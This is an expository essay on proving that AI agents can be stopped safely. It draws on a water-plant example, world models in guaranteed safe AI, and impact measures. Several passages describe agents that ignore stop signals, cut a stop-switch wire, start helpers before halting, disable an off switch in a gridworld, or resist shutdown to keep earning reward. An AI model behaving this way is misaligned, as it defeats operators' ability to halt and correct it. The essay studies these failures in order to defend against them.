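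More recent evidence mostly fits this pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, are in the specifications and proofs. In February 2026, before Kobeissi's latest revision, Bhargavan wrote on behalf of libcrux's developers that nobody had yet found a bug in the library's verified code (*The strengths and limits of formal verification*).

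Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL*, which has about 245,000 lines of verified source code. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified code that connect the library to different kinds of computer.

The software used to check a proof can also be faulty. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* described an AI agent's attempt to break a verified compression library written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In more than 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but found one in the Lean software that every Lean program relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made it accept a very short, bogus proof of the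 theorem. A shutdown proof checked by one of those versions would have relied on a faulty checker.

### Testing a shutdown proof with agents that should fail

Suppose engineers want to prove that the water plant's tank won't overflow in the hour after a stop. An open valve delivers 2 litres a minute, or 120 litres in an hour, so they assume that the tank always has at least 120 litres of free space. The model tests this assumption every minute.

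An agent that opens the valve and never closes it now passes. If the tank starts with 120 litres free, only 118 are left after a minute, so the run counts only if somebody has drawn at least 2 litres by then. In effect, the model assumes that people always draw enough water to make room in time. If nobody draws any water at the real plant, 30 litres are left after 45 minutes. If an operator stops the agent then, the tank will overflow 15 minutes later.

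Engineers can find this error by asking the question behind Theorem 1, whether the free space in the model can stay as the agent left it. In this model it can't. The engineers should choose the free space only at the start and let the model calculate it from then on. Assumptions that the model tests in every cycle are safer if they concern only things the agent can't change, such as the maximum flow the valve can physically pass.

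Theorem 2 concerns whether an agent that ignores the stop signal would also pass. If it would, the model may contain no stop signals, or something else may be halting the agent, such as a timer that cuts its power. Using a timer can be a good design, but the guarantee then comes from the timer, and a proof about the agent's program adds nothing to it.

An environment model that exposes one faulty agent may still let another pass. Suppose the model delivers stop signals only when the agent is between tasks. An agent that ignores the signal fails the proof, as it should. But an agent that checks for the signal only between tasks passes, even if one of its tasks takes an hour. Engineers therefore need to test the model with several faulty agents, each of which should violate a claim they care about.

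| Faulty agent | Claim it should violate | Likely cause if the proof still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the stop signal | The agent halts in time | The model has no stop signals, or something else halts the agent |
| Checks for the signal only between tasks | The agent halts in time | Signals arrive only between tasks |
| Starts a new helper just before halting | Everything the agent started stops | The model has no variable for helpers |
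| Halts with the valve open and 30 litres free | The tank doesn't overflow within an hour | An assumption keeps making room in the tank |
| Cuts the wire to the stop switch | The switch keeps working | Every switch counts as working, as in Nayebi's original definition |

Engineers can also replace the claim being proved with a false one, such as "1 = 2". If the proof still succeeds, either the assumptions rule out every run or the proof tool is broken. The check takes a minute or two and would have exposed the error in the x86_64 proof.

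A test for trivially true claims won't expose a claim that is merely too weak, which may be the more common problem when AI systems write the specifications. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures of a small language model trained to write verified programs. The specification was too weak in 60 of them and trivially true in only 4. These figures come from one small model, so they don't show how often newer systems make such mistakes, but they suggest that testing only for trivial claims would miss most of the faulty specifications.

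Fonseca and colleagues call testing with deliberately damaged programs "negative testing", and they built a tool that does it by disabling random pieces of code. The tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending on the function, to find a change that removed IronFleet's protection against repeated requests and still passed verification. An engineer who already suspects a particular gap can write the faulty program directly.

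Engineers can also measure how many faults a set of proofs would catch by putting known faults back into the code. Amusuo and colleagues did this with 89 old memory faults in four operating systems. The proof writers knew which functions were affected, but not what was wrong with them. Their proofs exposed 66 faults, and another 8 after they raised the proofs' limits or included more of the surrounding code. The remaining 15 stayed hidden, 10 of them because the checker ran out of memory. Engineers could test shutdown proofs the same way with faults from real agents, such as one in Claude Code where the stop tool removed a task from the list while its process kept running.

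All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the failure. An engineer who writes a faulty agent that schedules a payment just before halting will quickly discover that the model has no variable for payments, but only someone who has thought of payments will write that agent. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) points out that designers can't model aspects of the environment they don't know about. For the same reason, they can't write a faulty agent to test for those aspects.

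## Using a world model to bound effects after the halt

Designers can't model effects they haven't thought of, but they can write down the ones they have, so that other people can look for gaps. Guaranteed safe AI makes this written description part of the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

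Dalrymple and colleagues also ask that the world model cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should allow too many effects rather than too few. The requirement includes effects after the halt, so a flood fifteen minutes later counts as much as one while the agent is running. But the specification determines which effects are relevant. If it requires only that the water plant's tank not overflow, the engineers can leave the scheduled payment out of the model, but they must include a helper that might open the valve.

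### What remains of the model after a halt

In the formal definition, S is the set of states the world can be in, A is the set of actions the agent can take, and O is the set of observations it can receive. A world model is a function

m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over the agent's next observation and the next state of the world, and 𝒫 means the set of all subsets. So for each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions. Each distribution describes ordinary chance, and using a set of them lets the model also describe what economists call Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can express as a single probability.

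For example, suppose the engineers believe that an operator has a 5% to 20% chance of noticing the open valve and closing it in any given minute, but they can't be more precise. The model returns a distribution for each value in that range, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. If the tank takes 15 minutes to fill, the probability of an overflow is at most 0.95¹⁵, about 46%. It could be as low as 0.8¹⁵, about 4%, but the engineers can't guarantee that.

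The agent's policy, π, chooses actions based on its past observations and actions. The safety specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the level in the tank stays below the rim for an hour. The verifier calculates or estimates this value, and the system passes if the result is in a permitted range.

Now suppose the agent halts and leaves the world in state s. From then on, the only action the model receives is the null action, ∅. Let v_k(s) be the highest probability, among all the possibilities in the model, that something unacceptable happens within k steps. If s is already unacceptable, v_k(s) is 1. Otherwise v₀(s) is 0, and

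v_{k+1}(s) = max E_p[v_k(s′)], over all distributions p in m(s, ∅)

where s′ is the next state and E_p is the average under p. The policy doesn't appear in this formula. The agent's program affects the guarantee after the halt only through the state it leaves behind, so a sophisticated agent and a simple timer that leave the plant in the same state have the same post-halt guarantee.

The operator chooses when to press the stop switch, so the verifier has to consider every state in which the agent might halt and take the worst value of v_k. Each of these states must record everything that could still have an effect after the halt, because the model calculates the next state only from the current state and action. That includes the position of the valve, the running helper, the bank's queue and the notes that another agent will read.

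### Outputs and outcomes

Some shutdown claims need no world model. For example, "The agent sends no more than ten commands after receiving the stop signal" is a claim about the program's inputs and outputs. Outside systems, such as valves or a bank, can influence the program only through its inputs, so engineers can prove the claim for all possible worlds by covering every input.

"The tank doesn't overflow after the halt" is a claim about outcomes. No program can make it true in all possible worlds, because a pipe above the tank could burst an hour later whatever the agent does. Proving the claim requires a world model that excludes the burst pipe or makes it improbable.

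Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels of world model, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design | An agent trained on the plant's logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the water level |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | A system that proposes models of the plant and should give the engineers' own model enough weight |
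| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Water engineers check every variable and every influence |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | A proof that the tank equation follows from fluid mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in all possible worlds | The limit of ten commands after a stop signal |

Level 5 ranks highest because it relies on no assumptions about the world that could be false, but without such assumptions it can't provide a useful bound on post-halt effects. Level 4 is possible in principle, although Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough. The laws of fluid mechanics don't determine whether the tank has 30 litres of free space or 3, so somebody has to measure it. The level can also vary within one model, with strong guarantees for the equipment and weaker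 ones for people.

Levels 2 and 3 call for causal models because a model that only learns correlations can mispredict what happens after a stop. Suppose the plant's logs contain 200 stops, all for planned maintenance. The agent had closed the valves before each one, and the floor stayed dry every time. A simulator trained on these logs might predict a dry floor after an emergency stop with the valve open, because every stop in the data was followed by a dry floor. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from reasoning about what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. Pressing the stop switch is such a change. Zou adds that today's learned world models often leave out the assumptions and uncertainty bounds behind a safety claim.

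### How long the tank is safe

Suppose the agent halts with 30 litres of free space and the valve open, and the valve stays open. The engineers don't know the exact inflow, but they are sure it is between 1 and 3 litres a minute. The claim "no overflow within 8 minutes" holds for every flow in that range, since even the fastest would add only 24 litres. The claim "no overflow within 20 minutes" does not, because a flow of 3 litres a minute would add 60. It would be true if the flow were below 1.5 litres a minute, but the verifier has to reject it because the model allows faster flows.

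This guarantee runs out after 10 minutes, when the fastest flow would fill the tank. The true flow is 2 litres a minute, so the tank actually takes 15 minutes to fill, 5 minutes longer than the guarantee covers. If the engineers measured the flow more accurately and narrowed the range to 1.8 to 2.2 litres a minute, the guarantee would last about 13.6 minutes. No measurement can extend it beyond 15 minutes, because the tank then overflows. To get a guarantee for an hour, the engineers would have to change what the null action does, perhaps by fitting a valve that springs shut, or make the agent close the valve before it halts.

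The engineers could instead assume that all flows between 1 and 3 litres a minute are equally likely. An overflow within 12 minutes requires a flow above 2.5 litres a minute, so its probability would be 25%. This is more informative than "not guaranteed", but it could be badly wrong. If cleaning an upstream filter has just raised the flow to 2.9 litres a minute, the tank will overflow within 12 minutes. The guarantee for 8 minutes still holds, because 2.9 is within the assumed range.

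### When the model might be wrong

The 8-minute guarantee fails if the true flow is outside the engineers' range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple way to allow for errors in the model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, and a proof shows that the agent meets its specification for n steps of the model. The agent should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

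(1 − ε)ⁿ

Let each step be a minute, and let ε be 0.001. Over 100 minutes, the bound is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Suppose the agent then halts, and the engineers want the guarantee to cover the next 10,000 minutes, about a week. Because n counts steps of the world, it keeps growing after the agent's program has stopped. It reaches 10,100, and the bound falls to about 0.00004.

A bound of 0.00004 means that the proof guarantees only that the probability of success is at least 0.00004, which is almost no assurance. The true probability could be much higher, so the bound doesn't show that the plant will probably flood. To restore the bound to 0.90 for the whole period, the engineers would need an ε of about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller. Longer steps wouldn't help, because a model that is wrong with probability 0.001 each minute is wrong with probability of about 0.01 every ten minutes.

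The formula also requires the probability of an error at each step to be at most ε, given that the model has made no earlier errors. If the engineers know only that the overall probability of an error at each step is at most ε, they have to use the weaker bound 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.90 for 100 steps and zero for 1,000.

A steady error rate describes random faults better than omissions. A model that omits the scheduled payment is wrong from the start, even if the error doesn't show until 6 p.m. If the engineers think there is a 5% chance that they have left out something important, the bound becomes 0.95 × (1 − ε)ⁿ, which can't exceed 0.95 however accurately they model everything else.

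But ε can differ before and after the halt. If the valves are closed, the helper has stopped and nobody is drawing water, very little can happen that the model might get wrong. Suppose ε then falls to one in a million per minute. The week after the halt lowers the bound by only 1%, and the total is about 0.90 instead of 0.00004. Leaving the plant in a quiet state can therefore improve the guarantee as much as making the model a hundred times more accurate.

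### Deploying an agent for a limited time

One proposal in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" is to deploy an AI system for a finite horizon. At the end of each period, operations shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves the system again. This limits how long a faulty agent can keep acting. It also makes verification easier, because the agent makes fewer choices. If the agent can send any of ten commands each minute, there are 10⁸ possible sequences over 8 minutes but 10⁶⁰ over an hour.

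Shortening the deployment doesn't shorten its effects, though. If the agent runs for 10 minutes instead of 100 and the guarantee must still cover the following 10,000 minutes, n falls only from 10,100 to 10,010, and the bound rises from 0.000041 to 0.000045.

A limited deployment can also cause a flood, as a lease that expires too early can. Suppose the agent runs for 8 minutes at a time and the specification requires that the tank not overflow before the period ends. The agent begins with the valve open and 30 litres free. The verifier approves the first period because at most 24 litres can flow in. At the true rate of 2 litres a minute, 14 litres of space are left at the end. The agent now plans to close the valve after another 5 minutes. Up to 15 litres could flow in by then, so the verifier refuses to approve a second period. If the refusal simply shuts the agent down, the valve stays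 open and the tank overflows 7 minutes later. If the agent had continued, it would have closed the valve with 4 litres to spare.

The verifier applied the specification correctly both times, but the specification didn't cover what would happen after the period ended. A better one would require the plant to be in a safe state whenever the agent halts, including when the verifier does not approve another period. The engineers could prove once that the plant is safe for a week with the valve closed and the helper stopped, and reuse that proof for every period. Each new check would only have to show that the agent, or a backup system, can bring the plant to such a state in time. The guarantee would still depend on the model's accuracy over a whole week, but only for the plant's simplest states.

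### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Some critics doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for guarantees like these. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a world model just moves the problem, because somebody has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough, and reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but for AI safety would rather see people do threat modelling directly, by asking what they are worried about and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

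A world model is useful for the tank because it replaces the vague question "Is it safe to stop the agent?" with one that an engineer can investigate with a bucket and a stopwatch, which is whether more than 3 litres a minute can come through the valve. It is much less useful for people, since "What will the staff do next week because of the messages the agent sent them?" is no easier to answer as part of a world model. Engineers need threat modelling in both cases to discover that there is a payment or a message to model, but an operator can't learn from a list of threats whether there are 8 minutes or 20 to reach the valve.

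Critics also object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, so they can at most guarantee something about a rough approximation of the world over a short time. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model can be sound without being exact. The tank example again supports this reply, because the guarantee for 8 minutes is correct even though the range of 1 to 3 litres a minute is imprecise.

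The critics are right that the horizon matters, because uncertainty grows after a halt. After 8 minutes, between 8 and 24 litres of water could have flowed in, a range of 16 litres. After an hour, the range is 120 litres, four times the free space. While the agent is running, it can measure the water level and start again from a much narrower range. Once it halts, the range keeps widening unless someone or something else measures the level.

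Finding a useful range for people's behaviour is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with nondeterminism. If the set of possible behaviours includes an employee who opens the valve by hand, every agent fails, including one that closed the valve and halted properly. If the engineers exclude this employee, the guarantee depends on nobody opening the valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right for shutdown, since an operator who presses the stop switch without consulting a model still assumes that stopping is better than continuing.

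They also argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is less convincing for a halted agent, because a running agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose the plant's agent underestimates the village's water use by 1 litre a minute. It checks the reservoir every minute and adjusts the pump, so the shortfall stays at about a litre. After a halt, nobody adjusts the pump, and the extra use would empty a 600-litre reserve in ten hours. An agent can therefore run a plant well with a model that is too inaccurate to predict what the plant will do without it.

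Designers can sometimes avoid needing a difficult world model, as a disagreement about DNA synthesis shows. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal for machines that verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans, saying this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters respond that the machine could make only sequences on an approved list. Proving that it follows the list requires no biology, because the claim is about the machine's outputs. Biologists still have to decide what belongs on the list, but they can study each sequence in advance.

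In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier has to approve an output before it can affect the world. The water plant's engineers could similarly allow only commands whose later effects they have studied, such as opening a valve for at most five minutes, after which a mechanical timer closes it. If the agent can't start programs, contact people or write files, the engineers don't have to model the helpers, messages and notes it might leave behind. The agent would be less useful, since it could no longer pay suppliers, and somebody would have to check that the plant has those timers.

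This approach works best where engineers understand the system well and individual people's choices don't matter much. Supporters mention electricity grids and supply chains as good candidates, and generally don't expect it to produce safe chatbots. It suits an agent that only operates valves, but not if the agent also negotiates with suppliers by email.

### World models learned from data

Engineers can write the equation for a tank by hand, but for a complicated plant they may need a model learned from data. Several papers from 2026 examine when a guarantee proved in a learned model also holds in the real world.

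*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers proofs that a system will eventually reach a desired state with probability 1, which could be one where the plant is at rest. The proof uses a function V that falls by at least ε′ on average at every step in the learned model. In the real world, the average fall may be smaller because the learned probabilities are slightly wrong. If the total error in these probabilities is η and V is never greater than B, the average fall is smaller by at most Bη, so the proof remains valid if Bη is less than ε′.

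For example, let V be the expected number of minutes until the plant comes to rest, according to the learned model. In that model, V falls by an average of 1 each minute. If V is never more than 50, the proof carries over to the real system as long as η is below 0.02. If η is 0.01, V falls by an average of at least 0.5 a minute in the real system, so the plant comes to rest within 100 minutes on average rather than 50. But the paper assumes that the learned model has the same states and actions as the real system. It allows for a wrong estimate of how often the helper opens the valve, but not for a model that leaves out the helper.

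*Dual-Frontier* (2026) bounds a learned model's prediction error by summing the error over all the steps in the horizon. If the model is predicting the probability of a flood, and its probabilities are off by up to 0.001 at each step, the bound is 0.1 over 100 steps. Over 10,100 steps the bound is 10.1, which is useless because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose a model predicts a flood risk of 1.0% if the agent halts immediately and 1.1% if it first closes the valve. With an error of 0.2 percentage points, closing the valve could actually be safer. But a model can also get the transitions completely wrong and still predict every policy's value correctly, for example if its errors concern only the colour of the water. Whether the ranking can be trusted depends on how the error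 in the predicted values compares with the difference between the options.

Engineers can't always estimate the error from data. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) proves that if nothing limits a model's error away from the observed data, a certifier that never gives a false guarantee must either decline to answer or return a range of outcomes that may be arbitrarily wide. To avoid this, the paper's method needs a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to another. Suppose the model's flow is off by 0.1 litres a minute at one water level, and the error can change by at most 0.01 litres a minute for each centimetre. Then 20 centimetres away, the error is at most 0.3 litres a minute. The limit has to come from a source other than the data, such as an analysis of the physics, because observations can disprove it but can't confirm it for states nobody has observed.

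A plant's logs mostly describe the plant with something in control, since engineers rarely leave one uncontrolled to observe it. A model learned from those logs therefore has little data on what happens after a halt, which is a serious problem for bounding post-halt effects. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a similar gap in a warehouse. A delivery agent trains mainly in one corridor, then finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, although the model was not trained on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified, and notes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often fail to adapt as the agent's behaviour changes.

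*World Models in Pieces* (2026) also certifies a model one part at a time. It infers transition probabilities from an agent's choices and bounds the error for each transition on which the agent has passed a competence test. An agent that runs the plant very well might pass the tests for filling and emptying tanks, but that wouldn't certify the model's predictions about the plant when nobody is running it.

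Learned models are also risky when an agent uses them to choose how to shut down. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a model's predictive accuracy isn't enough to establish safety. One reason is that an agent searching for the best action can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If the agent compares 50 shutdown routines and picks the one with the lowest predicted flood risk, it may pick the one whose risk the model underestimates most.

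*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) provides some evidence that verified protection can work on real machines. It reports tests of an indoor robot with a verified "shield" that can override unsafe actions. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, while its collision rate without the shield was 27.8%. It completed its task in 61.1% of runs with or without the shield. Eighteen runs are too few to show that collisions are rare, because a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 18 without one. The guarantee comes from the proof, which relies on correctly calibrated sensors. The proof also relies on the shield continuing to run, so it doesn't bound what happens after everything on the robot has stopped.

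### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these problems through Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which check an AI system's outputs before they take effect.

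The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI had improved faster than expected. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools, but Dalrymple now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the funding competition.

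Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for specialised AI to tools that help people and AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. Ammann also writes that an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

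The programme is starting with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections, including those used by water systems and power grids. This could prevent an attacker from sending commands to the plant's valves. But "the firewall never lets an unauthorised message through" is mainly a claim about a program's outputs, so proving it requires a much simpler world model than proving a claim about floods.

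Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the physical systems that the tools might eventually cover. Two of ARIA's active theoretical projects would also be relevant to a halted plant. One, at the University of Oxford, is on certifying AI agents in the world. The other, at the University of Birmingham, is on certificates similar to the function V, which falls until a system reaches a desired state.

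The planned tools are also meant to express different kinds of safety specification. One of Ammann's examples is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. An agent that closed the valve and halted could meet such a specification even if an employee later opened the valve, as long as the employee would have done the same without the agent.

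## Limiting lasting effects with impact measures

A safety specification rules out only the outcomes its designers thought to include. Researchers developed impact measures to guard against other harmful outcomes without having to describe everything people value, which is too hard. An impact measure penalizes the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. An agent at the water plant might then avoid flooding the floor even if nobody told it to keep the floor dry. The approach relies on people having already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that a large unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good.

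Most proposals have a common form, which Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write roughly as

reward = task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state)

The baseline state usually comes from an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had not acted. The function d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. If λ is too small, the penalty doesn't change what the agent does, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing.

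### Reachable states and attainable rewards

Relative reachability measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach various states of the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps from x to y. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can get there in exactly three steps, R is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it can never get there, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

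d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. Suppose the plant has ten possible states, all reachable from the baseline, and γ is 1, so that only permanent losses count. A flood that destroys the main pump makes four states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.4. If the flood also destroys the backup pump and makes three more states unreachable, the penalty is 0.7. Older measures depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. They would give the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had destroyed the main pump would have no reason to spare the backup.

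Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise this to attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals that the agent isn't pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward for goal i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. With ∅ for the null action, the penalty and the agent's new reward are

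penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

An agent that breaks a vase can no longer pursue any goal that involves the vase, so the auxiliary goals don't have to describe what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough in small gridworlds, where an agent moves around a board of squares.

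AUP penalizes gains in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. An agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal, so avoiding shutdown preserves a great deal of ability it would otherwise lose. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't count that retained ability.

### How far ahead to look

Suppose the only measured quantity is the free space in the tank. The valve is closed, 30 litres are free, and the agent opens the valve. One minute later the tank has 28 litres free instead of 30, so the penalty for opening the valve is 2/30, or about 0.07. If the comparison runs forward 15 minutes, the tank has no free space instead of 30 litres, and the penalty for the same command is 30/30, or 1.

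The basic AUP formula gives roughly the smaller figure, because Qᵢ assumes that the agent does its best at the auxiliary goal from the next step onwards. An agent doing its best to preserve free space would close the valve after a minute, which a halted agent would not do.

Turner and colleagues used an off switch to demonstrate the problem. In their gridworld Correction, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, the value they used. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1, although the agent would lose about 250 by shutting down.

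A version of AUP that used this one-step comparison disabled the switch, but a version that used a perfect model of the gridworld to compare the two futures up to the ninth step did not. Researchers call these longer comparisons inaction rollouts, because the model has the agent take only null actions after its first action.

At the plant, a rollout of nine one-minute steps would show 18 litres flowing in but no flood, for a penalty of 0.6. The version by Krakovna and colleagues counts all later steps, multiplying the weight by γ at each one. The penalty for opening the valve is then 0.93 if γ is 0.99, and 0.53 if γ is 0.9. Even with the higher γ, a payment scheduled for nine hours later would have only about 0.4% of its full weight.

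An inaction rollout predicts what would happen if the agent halted right after its action, which is what an engineer planning for shutdown needs to know. Lindner and colleagues consider this a weakness, because an agent that jumps can't take its planned landing into account. Their criticism is fair for ordinary operation, but an operator might press the stop switch while the agent is in the air. Suppose the agent can choose between an ordinary valve and one with a mechanical timer that closes it after five minutes. With a long enough rollout, the penalty is 1 for the ordinary valve and 10/30 for the timed valve, so the agent has a reason to prefer the timed one even if it plans to close the ordinary one itself.

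The Correction test checked whether an agent accepts shutdown. It couldn't show whether the agent leaves a safe world behind, because the episode ends when the agent shuts down. Later experiments included longer-lasting effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested AUP, with a single auxiliary reward, in SafeLife, a game in which a disturbed pattern of cells can keep changing for many steps.

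### Three baselines for the same tank

Suppose the agent's task is to add 10 litres to the tank. It opens the valve, waits five minutes and then receives the stop signal, with 20 litres still free. The table shows the penalty for each of its options under three baselines: the state in which it started, the state the plant would be in if it had never acted, and the state that would result if it did nothing from now on. The penalty is the difference in free space after an hour, divided by 30 litres. (AUP's own scale would divide by zero in the last column, because doing nothing leaves no free space.)

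| What the agent does after the stop signal | Starting state | Never having acted | Doing nothing from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts with the valve open | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Closes the valve, then halts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Closes the valve, drains the 10 litres, then halts | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two baselines agree here because only the agent changes the tank. Suppose instead that villagers draw 12 litres during the hour. If the agent had never acted, 42 litres would be free, compared with 30 in the starting state. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that does nothing receives a penalty of 12/30 for what the villagers drink, which it could avoid by refilling the tank or cutting off their supply. Krakovna and colleagues observed similar interference in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using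 relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which is doing nothing from now on, avoids interference but creates a different problem by penalizing the agent for preventing a flood. Once the valve is open, doing nothing leads to a flood, so the baseline includes the flood. Halting with the valve open therefore has no penalty, while closing the valve preserves 20 litres of free space and counts as an impact of 0.67.

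Penalizing only losses, as relative reachability does, would remove the penalty for closing the valve. But halting with the valve open would also carry no penalty, so the agent would still have no reason to close it. The agent might also resist shutdown, since in the Correction test the versions that penalized only losses disabled the off switch. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from resisting shutdown but also from preventing the flood.

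A bad baseline can also leave unrelated damage unpenalized. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car on a winding road would crash whenever its driving agent did nothing, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. At the plant, an agent that had left the valve open could drop a box of paper filters on the floor without penalty, because the flood would have ruined them anyway.

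### An agent that has to clean up

Engineers might reasonably ask the agent to close its valves before halting. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for delivering the 10 litres, and λ is 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments. With the stepwise baseline and an hour's rollout, the penalty for opening the valve is 0.67, so the agent ends up with 0.33 if it then halts with the valve open. Closing the valve first adds a penalty of 0.45, which lowers the total to −0.12. The agent therefore does best by leaving the valve open and flooding the plant, even though the penalty was meant to prevent side effects.

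*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case, in which an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The paper recommends comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted.

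This solves the problem with the valve, because with one penalty at the end of the hour, the agent ends up with 0.78 if it closes the valve and 0.33 if it halts with the valve open. But it can keep the full 1 by draining the 10 litres after collecting its reward, a behaviour researchers call offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, agents took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected the reward for saving it, and put it back on the belt to break.

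Krakovna and colleagues suggest making the reward depend on whether the result lasts. If the plant's agent earns its reward only if the tank still contains the 10 litres after an hour, draining them earns 0, so the agent does best by closing the valve. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no finished state, and that a large reward for a finished state may lead the agent to ignore the harm that comes with it. An agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The engineers could reduce this incentive by scoring the tank whether or not the agent is still running, although the agent might still gain by staying on to guard the water.

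Lindner and colleagues would rather use a causal model of the task to distinguish the means from the result, so that the agent could undo things it did on the way to its goal but not the consequences of reaching it. The agent could close the valve, since opening it was only a means, but would have to leave the 10 litres in the tank because they are the result. This seems like the right distinction, but they describe it as a direction for research and haven't extended it to tasks without a clear goal.

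Clean-up can also be part of the task, with no impact penalty. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), each task has a setup phase, a work phase and a phase for restoring a neutral state, for example by deleting a file the agent created. At the plant, "neutral" could mean that the valve is closed and the helper has stopped. In the paper's system, the agent must complete each phase before it can move on, but it can run out of steps before it finishes cleaning up. A stop signal in the middle of a task would also leave the clean-up unfinished.

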